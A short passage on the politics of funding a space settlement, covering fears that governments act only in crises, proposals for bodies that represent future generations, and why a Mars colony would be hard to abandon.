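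He fears that governments would overcome their reluctance to build a settlement only in bad circumstances. They might rush to build one after discovering an asteroid three years from impact, or a dictatorship might build one to preserve its own rule. He therefore supports proposals for citizens' assemblies or a second legislative chamber to represent future generations. Either body could decide to spend the money on shelters instead.

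His argument applies mainly to governments. A private founder who cares about the distant future does not need voters' approval, though shareholders may be impatient too. Nick D and Rob S add that a government would find a settlement hard to abandon even if it lost interest, because bringing the settlers back from Mars would cost billions of dollars over several years.
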